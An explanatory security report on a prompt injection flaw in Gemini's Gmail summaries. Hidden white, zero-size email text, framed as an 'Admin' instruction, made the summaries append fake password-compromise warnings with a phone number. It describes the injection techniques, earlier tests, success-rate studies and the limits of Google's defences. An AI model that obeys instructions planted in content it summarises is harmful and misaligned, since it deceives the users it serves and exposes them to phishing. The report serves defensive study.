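# Hidden email text that made Gemini's Gmail summaries show fake security warnings

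## What was reported, who found it and what was already known

In July 2025, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI published a flaw in Gemini for Workspace, Google's AI assistant in Gmail, Docs, Drive and its other office products. The flaw let the sender of an email write part of Gemini's summary of it. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the recipient opened an ordinary-looking email in Gmail and clicked "Summarize this email". Gemini's summary ended with a fake warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a telephone number to call and a reference code to quote. The sender had hidden the warning in the email as tiny white text, together with an instruction to repeat it.

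A false security warning like this is phishing, which means deceiving people into giving up passwords, money or access. The warning gave a telephone number, so the theft itself would happen by voice, when a worried reader called the attacker. The technique that put the warning into the summary is called indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text a language model receives as input. Anyone typing to a chatbot can try to make it break its rules, but in an indirect injection the attacker never types to the model. *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024) defines it as a third party taking control of the model through material it reads, such as documents, emails or websites. Google describes it as an attacker sharing malicious content with a user, who then brings it into a prompt without meaning to.

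### From a button to a default

At first, Gmail summarised emails only when the user asked. In May 2024 Google announced a summarise button for the Gmail mobile app. Google's *Gemini in the side panel of Gmail is rolling out now* (2024) announced the general release, on 24 June 2024, of a panel beside the web inbox that could summarise a thread, suggest replies and answer questions about the user's mail. Google sold these features to businesses and schools through a Gemini add-on and to individuals through a paid plan.

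On 29 May 2025, Gemini summaries began to appear automatically at the top of some messages in the Gmail phone app, mainly long threads and messages with several replies (Google, *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app*, 2025). For other emails, users still had to click a button. The flaw became public six weeks later, and some coverage confused it with the new cards. TechSpot, for instance, wrote that the attack exploited the "autonomous nature" of the summaries, but in Figueroa's account the victim clicks the button. The demonstration email was a single message from a stranger with no replies, which is not the sort of message Google designed the cards for, so it is far from clear that it would have triggered one.

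The number of people with access to the summaries has grown a great deal since then. Google made thread summaries free for everyone on 8 January 2026, starting in the United States and in English; the date comes from Munis (2026), *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* put the number of Gmail users at 3 billion, though few of them got the feature immediately. In the spring of 2026, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, free personal accounts still had thread summaries only in the United States, while paying customers had them worldwide in eight languages. From 10 November 2026, Google (2026) extended the summaries, now called AI Overviews, to all Workspace users aged 18 and over. They are on by default, but users and administrators can switch them off. According to Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview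 conversation summaries*, a user who does not want them must turn off all of Gmail's "smart features", which also removes the writing and proofreading tools.

Google cautions on the same help page that Gemini's suggestions "don't represent Google's views". The attack depends on readers believing that the fake security warning comes from Google. It looks as if it does, because it appears inside Gmail in a box that Google built.

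### The disclosure record

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN (the 0Day Investigative Network) in 2024 to pay researchers who report flaws in generative AI. 0DIN's official entry for this flaw, *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), credits the find to someone named only as "blurrylogic". It says the flaw was disclosed on 4 February 2025 and published on 10 July 2025. 0DIN rated the severity medium and the social impact moderate, the second level on its scale, which is for flaws that might spread misinformation or create "low-stakes safety risks". Figueroa explained that the social impact was moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, like spam, but each victim would still have to do something before being harmed.

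In Figueroa's post, the victim opens the malicious email and asks for a summary of it, while in the entry the victim asks Gemini to summarise all unread emails. The difference has some practical importance. A victim who asks for a summary of all unread emails may not have opened or even noticed the attacker's message, and the false warning is harder to trace because it appears at the end of a summary of other people's emails. 0DIN did not publish separate results for the two cases.

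Several outlets wrongly credited the discovery to Marco Figueroa. He manages Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, as Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) correctly reported, and wrote the public post of 10 July. The post opens by crediting the demonstration to "a researcher" who had submitted it, without giving the pseudonym. Tom's Guide said Figueroa detected the flaw, Notebookcheck said he identified it, and SC Media's *Phishing potentially facilitated by Google Gemini exploitation* said he reported it through the programme, which he manages. A few outlets were more careful, including iTnews, whose *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* referred to an unnamed researcher, and Android Authority, whose *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) named blurrylogic.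 The mistake deprives the finder of credit and makes the discovery look like an event of July 2025, when it was at least five months old.

It is uncertain how much of those five months Google had to work on the problem, because "disclosed" could mean either that the researcher told 0DIN, the bounty programme, or that 0DIN told Google. It does not mean that the flaw was made public, since 0DIN lists publication separately. 0DIN's published terms do not define the label, but they do give the order of steps, at least in the version of 2 October 2026. 0DIN first tries to validate a submission within two weeks, then reaches a contract with the researcher, and only then contacts the company. If the flaw is in an application and the company responds, the company has up to 120 days to fix it before 0DIN publishes.

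The two dates were 156 days apart. If blurrylogic sent in the report on 4 February, two weeks of checking and 120 days for Google account for 134 of those days, leaving a believable three weeks or so for the contract and delays. If Google heard on 4 February, 0DIN held back publication for 36 days longer than its current terms provide. The first reading fits better, and it means that Google learned of the flaw some time after 4 February. But this is an inference from rules that 0DIN may have changed since, and neither the entry nor Figueroa's post gives the date when Google was told.

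0DIN's entry for the flaw classifies it as "Prompt Injection", but its index, *Public Disclosures*, lists it as "Guardrail Jailbreak", a term for getting a model past its built-in restrictions. The classification would affect when 0DIN publishes, because under its terms a guardrail jailbreak is a flaw in the model, and 0DIN discloses such flaws only once it judges that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. Figueroa wrote on the day of publication that the technique "remains viable today", so 0DIN presumably handled the report as an application flaw, with a deadline for disclosure, and the label in the index is probably a slip or a leftover.

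### HiddenLayer's tests of 2024

Figueroa acknowledged that researchers had reported similar attacks against Gemini in 2024. The closest precedent came from HiddenLayer, an AI security company. On 25 September 2024, its researchers Jason Martin and Kenneth Yeung published experiments on Gemini in Gmail, Slides and Drive.

The researchers first tested the method with a joke. They sent themselves an email with a harmless subject line and a hidden instruction, then asked the Gemini side panel what the email was about. Gemini followed the instruction, addressing them by a ridiculous title and leaving out the email's contents. In the second test, they used hidden white text to instruct Gemini to announce that the user's password had been compromised and to send the user to a web address that imitated Google's, and Gemini displayed the alert.

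In Slides, Martin and Yeung put their instruction in the speaker notes of a presentation, and Gemini replaced its summary with a five-line poem built on the words of a well-known 1980s pop song. Gemini in Slides summarised a presentation automatically when the user opened it, so an injected summary could appear without the user asking for one. This was eight months before Gmail had its summary cards.

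Martin and Yeung also stored two documents in the same Drive account, a rant about bananas and a file containing the injection, and asked Gemini to summarise the rant. Gemini's answer followed the instructions in the other file. Gemini in Drive searches a user's files for relevant material before it answers, and the search had retrieved both documents. They then shared the malicious file with a second account. At first Gemini correctly replied that this account held nothing about bananas, but it offered to summarise the malicious file. After they added bananas to the file's title, the injection worked there too. An attacker could therefore reach a victim by sharing a document, without sending any email text for Gemini to summarise.

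Martin and Yeung reported the Gmail attack to Google, which declined to treat it as a security issue and closed the ticket as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Google said it already knew of the problem in their Slides report, and classed it the same way. HiddenLayer is the only source for these replies, and it did not publish Google's reasoning. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents counted the findings as a realised harm in its entry *Google Gemini for Workspace Exposed to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. This overstates the findings, because Martin and Yeung had attacked only themselves.

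The 2025 demonstration added little that was new in kind to these tests. Like them, it used white text in an email to make the assistant the victim consulted give a false alarm about a password. But the later attack was more polished. Martin and Yeung had told Gemini to give the alert and leave out the rest of the email, which gives a person who asked for a summary some reason to be suspicious. Blurrylogic's version added the warning after the normal response. It also used a telephone number instead of a link, so a filter for suspicious web addresses would find nothing. Its hidden text posed as an order from an administrator, while HiddenLayer's had imitated the markers that separate messages in a model's input.

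The more significant news was that such an attack still worked. According to iTnews, Google had published detailed countermeasures in June 2025, a month before Figueroa declared the technique viable. If that is right, an attack that Google dismissed in September 2024 had survived its first defences against attacks of this kind. The evidence that it survived them is weaker than the evidence for the rest, however, because Blurrylogic's report dates from February or earlier, before the countermeasures were public, and Figueroa did not say when anyone had last run the attack. Google's attitude had clearly changed by July 2025, when it no longer called the behaviour intended. It answered press questions by pointing to defences it was still introducing, and said it had no evidence of anyone using this attack on real victims.

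### Hidden text before language models

People were hiding text in emails long before AI assistants existed. Emails are built with HTML and CSS, as web pages are, so a sender can set text to size zero or match its colour to the background. In June 2018, the security company Avanan found criminals hiding text this way to get past Microsoft's filters, as Paganini (2018) reported in *ZeroFont phishing attack can bypass Office 365 protections*. The filters looked for emails that mentioned, for example, Microsoft or a password reset but did not come from a legitimate address. The criminals inserted zero-size characters into the words that the filters looked for. A person saw "Microsoft", but the filter processed every character regardless of size, so the word became a meaningless string. Avanan called the trick ZeroFont, and its researcher Yoav Nathaniel said in SecurityWeek's *Phishers Use 'ZeroFont'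 Technique to Bypass Office 365 Protections* that it showed one message to the filter and another to the user. Three years later, Avanan found a new ZeroFont campaign that had hit more than 1,000 mailboxes, 71 per cent of them in finance, according to Check Point.

A case from September 2023 is closer to the Gemini attack because its hidden words were meant for a human reader. Kopriva (2023), in *A new spin on the ZeroFont phishing technique*, examined a fraudulent job offer that had arrived at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run service that tracks online threats. The email began with a notice, in zero-size text, that a threat protection service had scanned and secured the message. The notice was invisible in the opened email, but Outlook's message list showed it because the list previews each email's opening words regardless of their size. A reader could easily take the false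 assurance there for the result of a virus scan. Kopriva thought the impact minor, though the email was a real attack.

Gemini's summary has the same weakness as Outlook's preview: both take text from an email's code and show it where the reader trusts the software more than the sender. The preview could only copy the first few words, but a language model can act on an instruction from anywhere in the message. Hidden text is not a reliable sign of crime, because legitimate companies use it too. A reader of Kopriva's post pointed out that Disney+ and others put invisible lines at the top of their advertising emails to control what the preview shows.

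## How hidden text becomes a warning in the summary

Figueroa breaks the attack into five steps: the attacker writes the email, the email reaches the victim, the victim asks Gemini for a summary, Gemini adds the false warning to the summary, and the victim does what the warning says. The attack fails if any step fails. The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the last.

### Writing and delivering the email

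Blurrylogic made the hidden instruction white and zero-size. An email program applies this styling when it displays the message but doesn't delete the words. Any software that extracts the text without displaying it gets every word.

White text alone hides the message poorly, since a reader who selects it with the mouse will see it. The attacker also needs the styling to be intact when the email arrives. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a similar attack that Gibney tested at the security company Forcepoint in August 2026. Outlook's editor removed the styling when a user pasted it in, but the styling arrived intact when a program sent the message.

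The next obstacle is the spam filter. Email filters rely heavily on links and attachments, because they can compare a link with lists of malicious sites and open an attachment in isolation to see what it does. This email has neither. Figueroa's claim that spam filters "see only harmless prose" cannot be quite right, because a filter receives the same code as Gemini, including the sentence about a compromised password, and hidden text is itself a warning sign. Google tells senders not to hide content with HTML and CSS, because Gmail might treat the message as spam.

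Honest senders hide text too, though, and not only to control inbox previews. Word to the Wise's *No, Google doesn't hate responsive design* (2024), which quotes the guideline, explains that companies do it to show different layouts on phones and computers. It interprets the guideline as aimed at spammers who pad their mail with invisible text to confuse filters. The security company Cisco Talos monitored that practice from March 2024 to July 2025 and saw it increase; one example was a scam posing as a message from PayPal. Criminals presumably would not keep using it if filters always caught it. But 0DIN published no delivery test, and it is unknown how often Gmail would have stopped blurrylogic's email.

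### The request, and what the model receives

The email reaches the model when the user asks for a summary. An email assistant typically combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into a single text, and the model writes its answer from that text.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why this arrangement is hard to secure. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published it in December 2025. The title refers to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone typed a database command into a web form that asked for something like a name, and the database ran it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

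A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, so a sentence in an email can influence that prediction just as a sentence from the user can. In David C's example, a job applicant writes a CV with a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. The recruiter's software passes the CV to a model for scoring, and the model follows the instruction.

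Developers tag text from the user differently from outside material such as a web page, and they train the model to obey the first and only use the second as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how reliably models identify the source of text from these tags. They trained a simple classifier to infer, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was assigning to each piece of text. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and tagged them as outside material. In four open models, the classifier still gave this text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of coming from the user, so the way the text was written counted for more than its tag.

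In the attack 0DIN described, the warning appears only if the user asks for a summary, which is partly why 0DIN thought the social impact only moderate. But a journalist for Information Age, an Australian technology publication, found that hidden instructions also worked in the summaries Gmail generates automatically for longer threads. The article, which also ran as Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*, describes a repeat of the attack in which Gemini displayed a warning that sent the reader to a link instead of a telephone number.

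This weakens 0DIN's point considerably, because nobody has to click a button to get those summaries. The point still partly holds, because the victim must call the number or follow the link, and a first email from a stranger is not a long thread, so the attacker would need some way into a conversation. The article gives no count of attempts, but it shows that the attack worked for someone other than the person who found it.

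### What Gemini did with the instruction

0DIN did not publish how many times blurrylogic tried the attack, how often Gemini repeated the warning or which version of Gemini was running. Conventional software usually gives the same result for the same input, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the success rate could be 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Without a version number, anyone who later fails to reproduce the attack cannot tell whether Google fixed it or the model happened not to produce the warning that time.

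Figueroa thought the attack worked because the hidden instruction was placed between tags labelled "Admin". He wrote that Gemini's "prompt-parser" treats text marked this way as a higher-priority directive. Startup Daily repeated this as fact, but it is an outsider's inference. 0DIN cited nothing from Google about how Gemini ranks instructions, and published no comparison with the same email without the tags. The instruction also addressed Gemini by name and told it what it had to do, which may have been enough without the tags.

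The tag may not have reached the model. Figueroa wrote that Gemini received it "verbatim", but the summary shows only that the words between the tags did. "Admin" is not a real HTML tag, but a program that converts an email to plain text will normally remove anything written as a tag, along with the colours and sizes, and keep the words. If Gmail did this before passing the email to Gemini, the tag had no effect on the summary.

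Other hidden instructions have worked without it. In 2024, Martin and Yeung presented theirs as a system message, with imitation message markers in front. They said the markers were not essential but often made an injection much stronger.

That remark fits an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who tested whether a claim about the source of an instruction makes a model more likely to obey it. They hid a command to upload a file of credentials in web pages that a model had to summarise. They framed the same command in 212 ways, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. They then made 1,000 attempts on one model and sorted them by how strongly its internal activity marked the command as the user's. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest. The top 5 per cent of frames by this measure all named the user as the source.

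So an "Admin" label, if it reached Gemini, could well have helped by making the instruction look as though it came from someone entitled to give it. Ye and colleagues tested neither Gemini nor that label. But if their account is right, blurrylogic exploited a general tendency of language models to accept claims of authority, and Gemini need not have a rule that favours an "Admin" tag.

### How often hidden instructions work

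Gibney reported the kind of numbers that 0DIN left out, though for a different assistant. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a brief instruction to summarise it. Gibney then ran two emails about an invoice through the add-in ten times each. The emails looked almost identical on screen, except that one had some extra white space before the sign-off.

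That one contained hidden text. The reader saw 537 characters, while the add-in sent 1,009 to the model, and the other 472 were white and of size zero. They gave a different amount and date, dismissed the visible text as a draft, and told the model not to mention the draft or the hidden notice. Gibney settled on four things to look for before running the test:

| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
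|---|---|---|
| False amount (€46,200) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date (3 September 2026, 14:00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of the person in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline (21 August 2026) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one, and none of the ten summaries hinted that the email contained two versions of the facts. This made the attack harder to notice from the summary than blurrylogic's. A reader might wonder why a password alert appeared under an email summary, but a wrong figure in an otherwise ordinary summary gives no such cue. Anyone who opens the email can still see the right figure.

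The attack's success in all ten runs is less conclusive than it sounds. Gibney used one message and one model, and set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to 0. At that setting the model almost always makes the same choices, so the ten runs are closer to one run repeated than to ten separate trials. The add-in also had no safeguards, which Gibney called the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The experiment did not test concealment and instruction separately. The model might have followed the same notice in plain sight, or it might have picked up the false figures without being told to prefer them. The security company ReversingLabs reported Gibney as saying that the attack succeeds reliably "in production conditions", but Gibney's own post describes an isolated laboratory with invented data.

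A broader test produced much lower rates. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made pairs of web pages, one clean and one with a hidden instruction, and had two models write a one-paragraph summary of each page. They read the summaries to see whether the instruction had taken effect. It took effect in 41 of 140 cases (29.3 per cent) for Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, and in 22 of 140 (15.7 per cent) for Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google.

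Verma and Yadav gave the models the full code of every page, so the hidden words were always in the input, but most of the time they had no visible effect. Only four of the eight hiding methods tested ever worked: the page's description tag, comments in the code, fully transparent text and hidden scripts. Verma and Yadav did not try white or zero-size text. Transparent text, the closest method they tested, accounted for 10 of Llama's 41 failures and 9 of Gemma's 22.

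These percentages do not transfer to Gmail, because the experiments used different models from the ones behind its summaries, and the published example of an instruction was a harmless request to write the summary like a pirate. A model might be more likely to follow that instruction than one to announce a stolen password. Still, success rates in the two experiments ranged from about one in six to 100%, and the rate for the attack 0DIN reported could be anywhere in that range.

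### Whether the reader believes it

The last step depends on the victim, who has to believe the warning, call the number and give the password to whoever answers. Anyone who ignores the warning or checks the account another way is safe.

Figueroa assumes that the victim will trust the notice. The usual argument is that people have learned to be wary of strange emails but not of the panel that summarises them. John Strand, who runs a security firm, told ReversingLabs that such attacks turn "garbage in/garbage out" into "garbage in/gospel out". The argument is plausible, but neither Strand nor Figueroa offered a study to support it, and the closest user studies tested other kinds of AI advice.

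Some studies suggest that people follow automated security advice too readily. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a computer with help from a security chatbot, which gave good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. They were most sceptical when the advice contradicted what they already knew, as when it told them to leave a laptop unencrypted. But the sample was small, and the tasks told participants to consult the chatbot. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 489 people and found that automated advice about a particular email worked better than general tips, but that mistakes in the advice could make people worse at spotting phishing.

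The position of a summary also seems to matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of Amazon products. The summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews, and negative summaries influenced them more than positive ones. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated how far the summaries had swayed them. When the summaries and reviews disagreed, the reviews had more influence. That is mildly reassuring about a false invoice, because the email shows the true amount, but less so about a false password alert, which nothing in the email contradicts.

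In the most relevant experiment, an AI's false alarms misled people less than its false reassurances did. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that labels suspicious emails as malicious or harmless. Some of the 167 security analysts saw the AI's verdicts, a few of which Bono had falsified, and the rest worked without them. When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 per cent of those who didn't. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54 per cent of those who saw the verdict judged the email malicious, compared with 48 per cent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

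A false security warning is an alarm, so this evidence suggests it might persuade fewer people than the argument about trust assumes. But Bono had told the analysts that the AI's alarms were right about 80 per cent of the time and its all-clears about 95 per cent, which gave them a reason to doubt the alarms in particular. They were also paid partly for accuracy and could examine the email's links and attachments, whereas someone reading a Gmail summary has only a warning and a telephone number.

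## What Google's defences do against this attack

In July 2025, Google told reporters that it knew of no real attacks using this method and that it had "deployed numerous strong defenses". In the statement Kovacs printed in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, a spokesperson said Google was hardening these defences through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Fox News reported that the company was deploying updated safeguards. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited to send emails*, a spokesperson referred the security news site BleepingComputer to a blog post on prompt injection and said Google was still introducing some of its measures.

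Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) appeared on 13 June, four weeks before 0DIN published the flaw, not "shortly after" as Android Authority wrote. It sets out a general plan and doesn't mention this flaw, but Google pointed to it when asked about the attack. Google was still rolling out part of the plan, so the dates don't show that it had failed.

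Neither Google nor 0DIN appears to have announced a fix since. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that related attacks, using instructions in emails and calendar invitations, could make Gemini switch on appliances in a user's home or give away the user's location. They reported that Google deployed mitigations for those specific attacks, and they then lowered their risk estimate to between very low and medium. Nobody has published a comparable reassessment of the fake password warning.

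### The June 2025 measures

Model hardening, Google's term for training the model to ignore instructions inside the content it processes, is the defence most relevant to this attack because it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the text. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes how an automated system repeatedly attacks Gemini to find injections that work. Engineers then train Gemini on those cases to carry out the user's request and ignore the injected one. Google DeepMind reported that this significantly lowered the success rate of attacks without much effect on ordinary tasks, but cautioned that "no model is completely immune".

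The injections used in this training tried to extract sensitive information, whereas this attack only has to make the model add a fake warning to its summary. Training against data theft may well help here too, but the announcement includes no test of this. Blurrylogic's demonstration may also have run on a model without this training, which Google DeepMind announced only in May 2025.

Content classifiers are separate models that check emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini uses them. If one recognises the hidden instruction, Gemini never summarises the email and the attack fails. Google was still rolling out these classifiers in June 2025 and gave no detection rate for them. The post says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure covers ordinary malicious mail and is little guide to how well Google catches emails written to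 manipulate a language model.

Google also places reminders around the content, telling the model to do what the user asked and disregard hostile instructions. This defence can fail because the reminders are part of the same input as the attacker's text, and the model has to weigh one against the other. The fake warning also conflicts very little with the user's request, since Gemini can write a good summary and then add the warning. Google DeepMind tested several similar defences, which worked against fixed attacks but became much less effective when the attacker adapted to them.

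Gemini checks web addresses with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces bad links with the words "suspicious link removed". This protection was incomplete in July 2025, when a Startup Daily journalist got Gemini to display a link in a false password alert. It also does not remove telephone numbers, and Google's list of defences includes no equivalent check for them.

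User confirmation doesn't help either. Gemini asks for approval before risky operations such as deleting a calendar event, but writing a summary isn't one of them. The attack relies on the victim, not Gemini, to act by making a phone call.

The last measure is a notice telling the user that Google has blocked something. The notice appears only if one of the other defences detects the attack. It may even make the fake warning slightly more believable, since people who have seen real security notices from Gemini have less reason to find another one odd.

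### What users should see now

When the defences work, Gemini leaves a message containing malicious prompts out of its summary, according to Google's help page for administrators. Gemini shows the notice "A security risk was identified and blocked" if everything the user asked about is suspicious, or "Some content was excluded for security reasons" if only some of it is.

In the attack Figueroa described, the victim asks about a single email, so they should get the first notice and no summary. In the version in 0DIN's entry, the victim asks about all unread emails, so Gemini should summarise all but the malicious one and show the second notice. If Gemini wrongly excludes a genuine email, the user would have to work out which one is missing, because the second notice doesn't identify it.

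Google's page for ordinary users is more cautious, saying only that Gemini "may" filter or block a response. Both pages give examples in which someone asks for a summary, and neither discusses the summaries that Gmail shows automatically. The user page also advises people to heed Google's warnings about content and avoid links from untrustworthy sources. This generally sensible advice offers little protection here, because the attack is a fake Google warning with no link. The real notices are usefully different from the fake one, since they report that Gemini has blocked some content and don't tell anyone to call a number about a stolen password.

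### How Google keeps the defences up to date

Gavish (2026) described the process behind these protections in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attack systems, public disclosures, and outside researchers whom it pays for reports. Its staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, catalogue its technique and effect, and assign it to a team.

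A system called Simula then generates variants of the catalogued attacks. Google retrains its classifiers on some variants and holds back others for testing. It also rewrites the reminders given to the model and uses the new examples to harden the model. To measure what a given defence contributes, it simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without that defence.

Since the catalogue draws on public disclosures, 0DIN's attack has presumably gone through this process. Google can also respond faster with what Gavish calls "point fixes", such as a rule that blocks a particular pattern of text. A point fix could stop the published email from working without making Gemini less likely to follow a differently worded one, so it is hard to say whether Google has fixed the flaw.

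Gavish gives no attack success rate, before or after any improvement. The only percentage in the post, a 75 per cent boost to the generation of synthetic data, measures Google's production of test material, not how well it protects users. The tests are sound in principle, because comparing results with and without a defence isolates its effect. But variants of catalogued attacks mainly show how Gemini handles attacks similar to those Google already knows. Evidence about other attacks has to come from the automated attackers and outside researchers. Gavish writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

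### Measured rates

The best public figures for email defences come from a contest that didn't include Gemini. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant, knowing which defences they faced. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Each was an email meant to make the assistant send a message that its user had not requested.

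Fewer than 1 per cent of the submissions in the first phase succeeded completely, about 3,000 out of 371,000. Another 21,400 made the assistant send exactly the right message but set off a detector, so detection stopped roughly 88 per cent of the emails that would otherwise have worked. The detectors differed greatly in quality. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran each of them on all the emails that had made the assistant use its sending function:

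| Detector | Caught in first phase (25,323 emails) | Caught in second phase (3,688 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, three versions | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

TaskTracker checks a model's internal activity for signs that an email has diverted it from the user's task. The judge is a language model prompted to detect injections in emails. Combined detectors caught up to 99.8 per cent of the first-phase emails. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

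The text classifiers did badly because ordinary emails are full of instructions. A colleague's request to send a confirmation can look the same as an attacker's. Google's content classifiers might share this weakness, but Google hasn't published enough about them to tell. Blurrylogic's email was probably easier to detect than many in the contest, since it gave Gemini an explicit order and addressed it by name.

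None of the detectors in the later comparison raised a false alarm on a set of harmless emails, but those emails were synthetic, and real mailboxes are messier. The judge costs much more to run than a text classifier, but teams that eventually beat it needed 506 attempts on average, compared with 89 for the classifier. The extra attempts are a real obstacle, though a smaller one for a criminal who can automate them and then send the successful email to thousands of people.

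The contest also casts doubt on tests that use stock attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had failed less than 5 per cent of the time on earlier benchmarks, but it failed 32 per cent of the time on attacks that people had written by hand for the contest.

Tests that do include Gemini are mostly of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent. Google DeepMind had hardened the Gemini 2.5 models and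 called them its most secure family to date.

One scenario in that competition resembled the Gmail case. A user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

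Later Gemini models have not done consistently better. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attacks succeeded in 41.9 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, compared with an average of 19.6 per cent across all the models tested. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash Preview was 20.2 per cent, but with only 94 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 13 and 29 per cent. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attackers manipulated a Gemini 3 Pro agent 56.3 per cent of the time in tasks such as preparing legal filings and handling privileged correspondence. The rate was about 65 per cent for agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about 10 per cent for those using Claude Opus 4.6.

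These percentages can't be compared to show whether Gemini is improving, because the tasks and attacks differ. They also measure agents built for testing, without the classifiers and filters that surround Gemini in Gmail. They do show that Google cannot rely on the model alone, which is consistent with its decision to add other layers. Google hasn't published the equivalent rate for Gmail with all the layers in place, which is needed to determine how well users are protected.

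### 0DIN's proposed fixes

In his post on the flaw, Figueroa recommended several further defences, some for Google and some for companies that use Gemini. He didn't report tests of any of them.

The most direct defence is to remove hidden text before the model receives the email. If Google removes the text only from the copy that goes to Gemini, a newsletter with a hidden preview line still looks the same to the reader, and the summary loses very little. But Figueroa also suggested that companies strip hidden styling from incoming mail and quarantine messages that contain hidden elements. That could expose or block text that honest senders hid on purpose, including preview lines and alternative layouts for phones.

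Hidden text is also hard to recognise reliably. Figueroa's rule for incoming mail looks for text that is white, fully transparent or of size zero. White text is visible on a dark banner, so the rule would flag legitimate headings. It would also miss text hidden in other ways.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the text that software extracts from a document with what a person would see. It first looks for passages that resemble instructions to a language model. It then makes an image of that part of the page, reads it with optical character recognition, and reports any suspicious words that are missing from the image. This method works however the words are hidden, and because it ignores hidden text that doesn't resemble an instruction, it should not flag most newsletters.

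PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that had one, and raised no alarm on six whose instructions were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, it flagged three, all wrongly, a false-alarm rate of 0.092 per cent. The detection test favoured PhantomLint, because Murray found many of the documents by searching for phrases typical of hidden instructions, and PhantomLint's default list contains similar phrases. Those phrases are mostly about job applications and peer review, so a false password alert might not match any of them. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none, so either the authors had removed them or the tool missed them.

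Only one of the documents was an email, and its instruction was visible. Speed is another obstacle for Gmail. On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint averaged 44 seconds for each of the real documents and 68 for each conference paper. Google has far more computing power and most emails are short, but it would have to run such a check on an enormous number of messages.

Removing all hidden text would solve only part of the problem. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a second study, led by Gibney at Forcepoint, in which forged content in an email thread changed an AI summary without hidden text or anything resembling a command. Readers have a chance of noticing such content only if they read the thread itself.

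Figueroa's second suggestion, an instruction telling the model to ignore invisible content, is easy to add. But if Gmail converts the email to plain text first, the model can't identify the invisible words. Otherwise, the instruction has the same weakness as Google's reminders. A related defence in the email contest marked the emails as outside material and told GPT-4o mini not to follow instructions in them. In the level where attackers also had to obtain a figure from another email, 53 per cent of the teams that tried to beat this defence eventually succeeded.

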